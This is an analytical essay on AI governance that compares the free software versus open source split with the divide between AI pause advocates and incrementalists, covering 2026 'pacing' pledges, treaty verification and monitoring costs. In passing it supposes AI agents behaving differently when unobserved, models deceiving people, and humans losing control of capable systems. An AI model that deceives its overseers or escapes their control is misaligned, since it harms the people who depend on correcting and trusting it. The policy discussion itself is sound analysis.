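PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute had been campaigning since 2023, but the companies did not change their position until the summer of 2026. The campaigning alone cannot explain that timing, but the breaches and the automation of AI research can, because they were new.

Three years of campaigning for a pause may still have affected what people did once they were alarmed. Employees who had never heard anyone propose a coordinated slowdown might have asked for better computer security instead. No one can tell from the sequence of events how many got the idea from pause advocates and how many would have thought of it anyway. The analogy between an AI race and an arms race is not hard to see, and several of the signers had worked on AI safety for years.

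Researchers could gather better evidence. They could show legislators the employees' letter, include a description of PauseAI's demands for half of them, and compare the two groups' support. They could also compare countries. News of the Hugging Face breach reached every parliament at about the same time, so if politicians responded more strongly where pause groups had already been meeting them, the meetings probably helped. Company records would be even more revealing. Internal memos showed what Microsoft thought of Linux, and the lawsuits that AI companies now face over loss of control of their systems may bring out similar documents about what executives thought of the protesters outside.

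## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The events of 2026 do not show how much pause advocates contributed, so evidence from the history of software would help. In software, the absolutists helped mainly by making things that the pragmatists could use, and their reputation seems to have hurt the pragmatists less than Raymond thought. Part of that lesson applies to AI safety, but the two AI camps want companies to do opposite things, and a pause needs far more people to agree than GNU did.

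Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the free software split and the split between pause advocates and incrementalists, so critics have not yet tested this one. The nearest published comparisons address whether companies should release their models, but not whether they should build them at all. Siegel (2026) writes in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* that the current fight over AI is a bigger version of the one he had with Stallman in the 1980s. Lawfare points out that Meta relies heavily on an analogy with open source software to defend releasing its models. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) recounts how "open source" kept free software's practices but dropped its connotations, then discusses companies that call restricted models open.

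| Mechanism | Free software and open source | AI safety | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Pragmatists used the absolutists' tools and licence | Each camp uses ideas from the other | Partly |
| Choice of name | "Open source" appealed to executives | "Pacing" attracted people who reject "pause" | Yes, but the demand changed too |
| Dilution | Companies call restricted AI models open source | "Pacing" can mean a 14-day wait | Yes |
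| Displacement | Locked devices run free code | Voluntary accords may take the place of laws | Possibly |
| Shared work | One program satisfied both camps | No developer can both pause and continue | No |
| Numbers needed | A few volunteers could start | Every leading developer must take part | No |
| Enforcement | Copyright holders could sue | Companies revise their own policies | Not yet |
| Independence | Advocates courted companies | Many advocates work for them | Only from open source's later years |
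| Correcting mistakes | Possible over decades | Perhaps impossible | No, and the lesson may reverse |

### What carries over

The best example of borrowing in AI safety is the conditional pause, in which each developer stops if the others do. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, protesters have asked chief executives to commit to this. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December 2026 he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. His position and the protesters' are closer than the camps' slogans suggest.

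In software, the borrowing ran mostly one way, but in AI safety it is less clear who borrowed from whom. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early GovAI paper, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause jointly when a test finds them. It noted that existing calls for a moratorium did not refer to such tests. It also cited a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The incrementalists' tests supplied the condition for a pause, and pause advocates had already made the idea of pausing familiar.

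Names have mattered in both cases. Mowshowitz thinks the employees' July letter gained signatures by using the word "pacing". But when programmers changed "free" to "open source", the software stayed almost the same, whereas "pacing" is both a softer word and a weaker demand than "pause". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will still be rapid. The success of "pacing" therefore doesn't show that executives would accept a pause under a better name.

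"Pacing" has also begun to cover a wider range of measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, may build AI above a set level of capability. At the other extreme, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

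In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the November announcement, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. The voluntary promise to wait 14 days for each would then add 84 days in total, which supports his complaint. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The law would still do much more than the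 promise, and people who use one word for both will find it hard to say which they support.

The software pragmatists had some protection against this. "Open source" came with written criteria from the start, and Elastic and Redis later changed their licences to meet them. "Pacing" has no such criteria, but someone could write them, perhaps specifying a minimum wait and an independent check. This would be easier to do before companies have built products and publicity around looser meanings.

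It is harder to judge whether partial wins will displace a pause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Lawmakers who dislike regulation could now argue that the companies have dealt with the problem. But the accord did not satisfy Amodei, who two months later was asking for a law with compulsory speed limits. Weak measures could displace more demand in AI than in software, because many voters already want slower AI development, whereas most users of locked devices had never wanted the right to modify them.

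### The two AI camps want opposite decisions

Work on a free program advanced both Stallman's cause and Raymond's, but a company deciding whether to train its next model cannot satisfy both AI camps. Pause advocates lose if it goes ahead, and if it stops, incrementalists lose the chance to study and safeguard a newer model, which Anthropic considers essential to its safety research. Good work by one camp can therefore set the other back on this decision. For example, a safeguard that reassures a regulator may make a halt less likely.

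The camps could still agree on a rule for stopping later. *The Scramble*, a September 2026 essay on how a US president might arrange a slowdown, argues for stopping just before AI can improve itself without limit. Its author is glad that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because those years brought benefits and taught researchers a good deal about advanced systems. Under this plan, a company could continue today and stop later without contradicting itself. But people would need to recognise the threshold when they reached it, and Anthropic has found its own tests too ambiguous for that. Much other work is useful to both camps in the meantime, such as protecting model weights from theft and finding out what AI agents do when nobody is watching.

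### A pause needs nearly everyone

GNU's compiler was useful as soon as Stallman released it, and each new program added to what users already had. A pause doesn't accumulate this way, because if three of the four leading developers stop, the fourth can keep advancing and take their customers. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), every state able to host frontier development would probably have to sign. This greatly weakens the lesson that a small, stubborn group can succeed while most people ignore it.

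However, a country with a lead can pause before every other country joins. *The Scramble* puts Chinese developers about six months behind the American frontier but guesses that they would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped, because they would no longer have newer American models to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same effect in a mathematical model. A follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, fewer of those discoveries are left to pick up, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

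AI Futures Project suggests that beginning with domestic rules may be good, although its longer plan puts international coordination first. If so, a short American slowdown looks more practical than the usual talk of a race implies. It would still use up part of the American lead, so the United States would have to reach a wider agreement before the lead ran out or speed up again.

### Companies can rewrite their own promises

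Copyleft let Stallman bind companies without asking them, because the Free Software Foundation owned the copyright in code the companies wanted. A responsible scaling policy binds the company that writes it, and that company can change it. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports. Anthropic's current policy contains a promise that looks a little like copyleft, though a competitor cannot sue Anthropic for breaking it. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

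The difference weakens the lesson for pause advocates in particular. Stallman's refusal to compromise affected what companies did because they needed his permission to use something valuable, whereas AI companies don't need anything from PauseAI.

Governments control things that AI companies need. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses proposals under which the countries in an agreement would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that governments could take the simpler step of limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. Both measures would attach a condition to something every developer depends on, much as copyleft attached one to code. But Stallman only had to write a licence, while pause advocates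 would have to persuade governments to act.

### Many incrementalists work for the companies

Raymond approached companies from outside and asked them to adopt software that might save them money. Many proponents of responsible scaling work for the companies they hope to restrain, and they are asking for measures that cost money or slow work down. An employee may sincerely decide that a restriction is impractical when the main obstacle is that the employer would hate it. We can learn little from open source's early success about how well people resist that pressure.

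The later history of open source is more informative, because the maintainers of Linux came to depend on companies and rejected a stricter licence partly to keep them. Incrementalists inside AI laboratories are in much the same position, but a larger share of their income depends on the companies.

Their best answer is that outsiders can't change how a company trains its models. The first step proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is a compromise between the two positions. Evaluators from an outside organisation would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies make the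 terms firm and public. The evaluators' independence will probably depend on whether a company can end the arrangement after a bad report.

### Mistakes may not be reversible

The software camps had decades to correct their mistakes. When TiVo found a way around version 2 of the GPL, the Free Software Foundation wrote version 3, and Elastic gave up open source for about three years before returning to it. AI is changing much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 500-fold in three years. Many pause advocates also believe that if people lost control of a sufficiently capable system, nobody would be able to try again.

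If they are right, the lesson about patience reverses. Stallman could welcome a half measure because the free software movement would have time to take the next step. Someone who expects an irreversible disaster within a few years should oppose a half measure that delays a halt, even if it does some good in the meantime.

Incrementalists reply that stopping at the wrong time can also be an irreversible mistake. Amodei argues that the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense because researchers could have done little with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If a pause had used up the public's patience then, another might not have been possible later.

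This is a fair point about 2023, though it assumes that people can tell roughly how close the danger is, which Häggström disputes with his fog analogy. It is a much weaker argument against a pause now. Amodei asked what researchers would do with the time, but he also calls current models an almost endless source of insight into alignment, so researchers could spend the pause studying them.

### What a verified slowdown would need

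In its June report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes these conditions.

Negotiators would first have to decide what to limit. The obvious candidate is computing power, because large training runs need many chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap on computing power would not amount to a pause, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. An agreement would therefore also have to restrict some research, which is much harder to track than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible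 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. A laboratory that accepted several of these would give outsiders a close view of its most valuable secrets.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In Gan's model, two rival countries choose whether to join an agreement that each could secretly break. Cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate monitoring costs each country 3, and the agreement is worth 10 to one country and 2 to the other. The second will not stay in, however much the first wants the agreement. A country's gain depends partly on how dangerous it believes AI to be. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software would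 lead to an all-powerful system, and a government that agreed would see little reason to pay for inspectors.

Gan also raises the problem that if chips keep improving or piling up during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. Suppose a hidden project would need 12 months at the start of a pause, and inspectors need six months to discover it and organise a response. If the computing power available to the project doubles every year and its speed rises in proportion, a project started one year into the pause would need six months, and one started after two years would need three. After the first year, the inspectors would be too late. In Gan's own example, which uses different assumptions, cooperation is sustainable for nearly 19 months. A longer agreement would have to limit the stock of chips or keep improving its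 monitoring.

Copyleft lost its hold on Apple for a similar reason, once the company could pay for a replacement for GCC.

Finally, the parties need to know how the agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds that most proposals plan for an exit, because restricting AI also means giving up its benefits. *The Scramble* raises the awkward question of who should approve the exit, since some parties would gain from resuming development and others from never resuming it.

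### What company leaders say they would accept

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Amodei made the most detailed offer. His first step is embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

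Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next is a shared requirement to test models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and last a full pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He writes that a country would lose little of its advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

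Altman has agreed to the evaluators and says OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. He accepts that safety work will slow AI down and thinks it is worth the delay.

There are reasons to discount some of this. Amodei's conditional support for a pause came within days of an essay that called pausing "infeasible and undesirable". The statements are compatible if he doesn't expect China to agree to a verifiable freeze, but then he can support a pause without expecting to have to carry one out. He also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it negotiates, which Chinese officials may see as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that Anthropic's call for a global pause had been less well received than the company hoped.

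A better test of sincerity is whether leaders make sacrifices to make the condition achievable. Anthropic did so when it accepted embedded evaluators and delayed a training run, but neither step would be enough to verify a freeze abroad.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in response to Amodei's September essay that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone, protected from competition law. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere would be outside the group, but his worry is reasonable. An agreement among rivals to develop more slowly could also keep prices high and newcomers out. Copyleft did not raise this concern, because anyone could use GPL code on the same terms as the largest company. A pacing agreement would be easier to defend if governments wrote the limits and applied them to every developer above a certain size.

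### Could pause advocates supply the tools?

GNU's great advantage was that its compiler already existed when Torvalds needed one. Pause advocates could help in a similar way if they had workable treaty terms and inspection methods ready when governments decided to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the strongest supporters of a halt, has already drafted an international agreement, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* uses as the basis for its catalogue. Other researchers can now use the draft, criticise it or take parts of it for a milder agreement.

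The field is small enough for a modest group to make a difference. *The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and says a crisis could plausibly multiply that number by 100 to 1,000. It predicts that the first deal will come together in two to four weeks and last about three months while officials prepare a better one. In that time governments would trust only what they already understood, such as spies, satellites and inspections of the few data centres large enough to matter. Elaborate locks built into chips could wait until more money arrived. The most useful preparation would then be plain work, such as inspection procedures, estimates of what satellites can detect, and a memo for the president on what to ask of China.

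These tools would also serve incrementalists, probably before they serve pause advocates. An inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped training can also confirm that it has waited 60 days. Such help would be the closest AI equivalent to GNU's help for open source, and neither camp would have to change its mind about a pause.

One important difference is that inspection methods are harder to test than a compiler. A programmer could download GCC, try it on a program and report a fault the same day, without a software company's approval. An inspection method has to be tested on a real data centre, so pause advocates will need cooperation from companies or governments to find out whether their tools work. The embedded evaluators are better placed to get that cooperation than people protesting outside.
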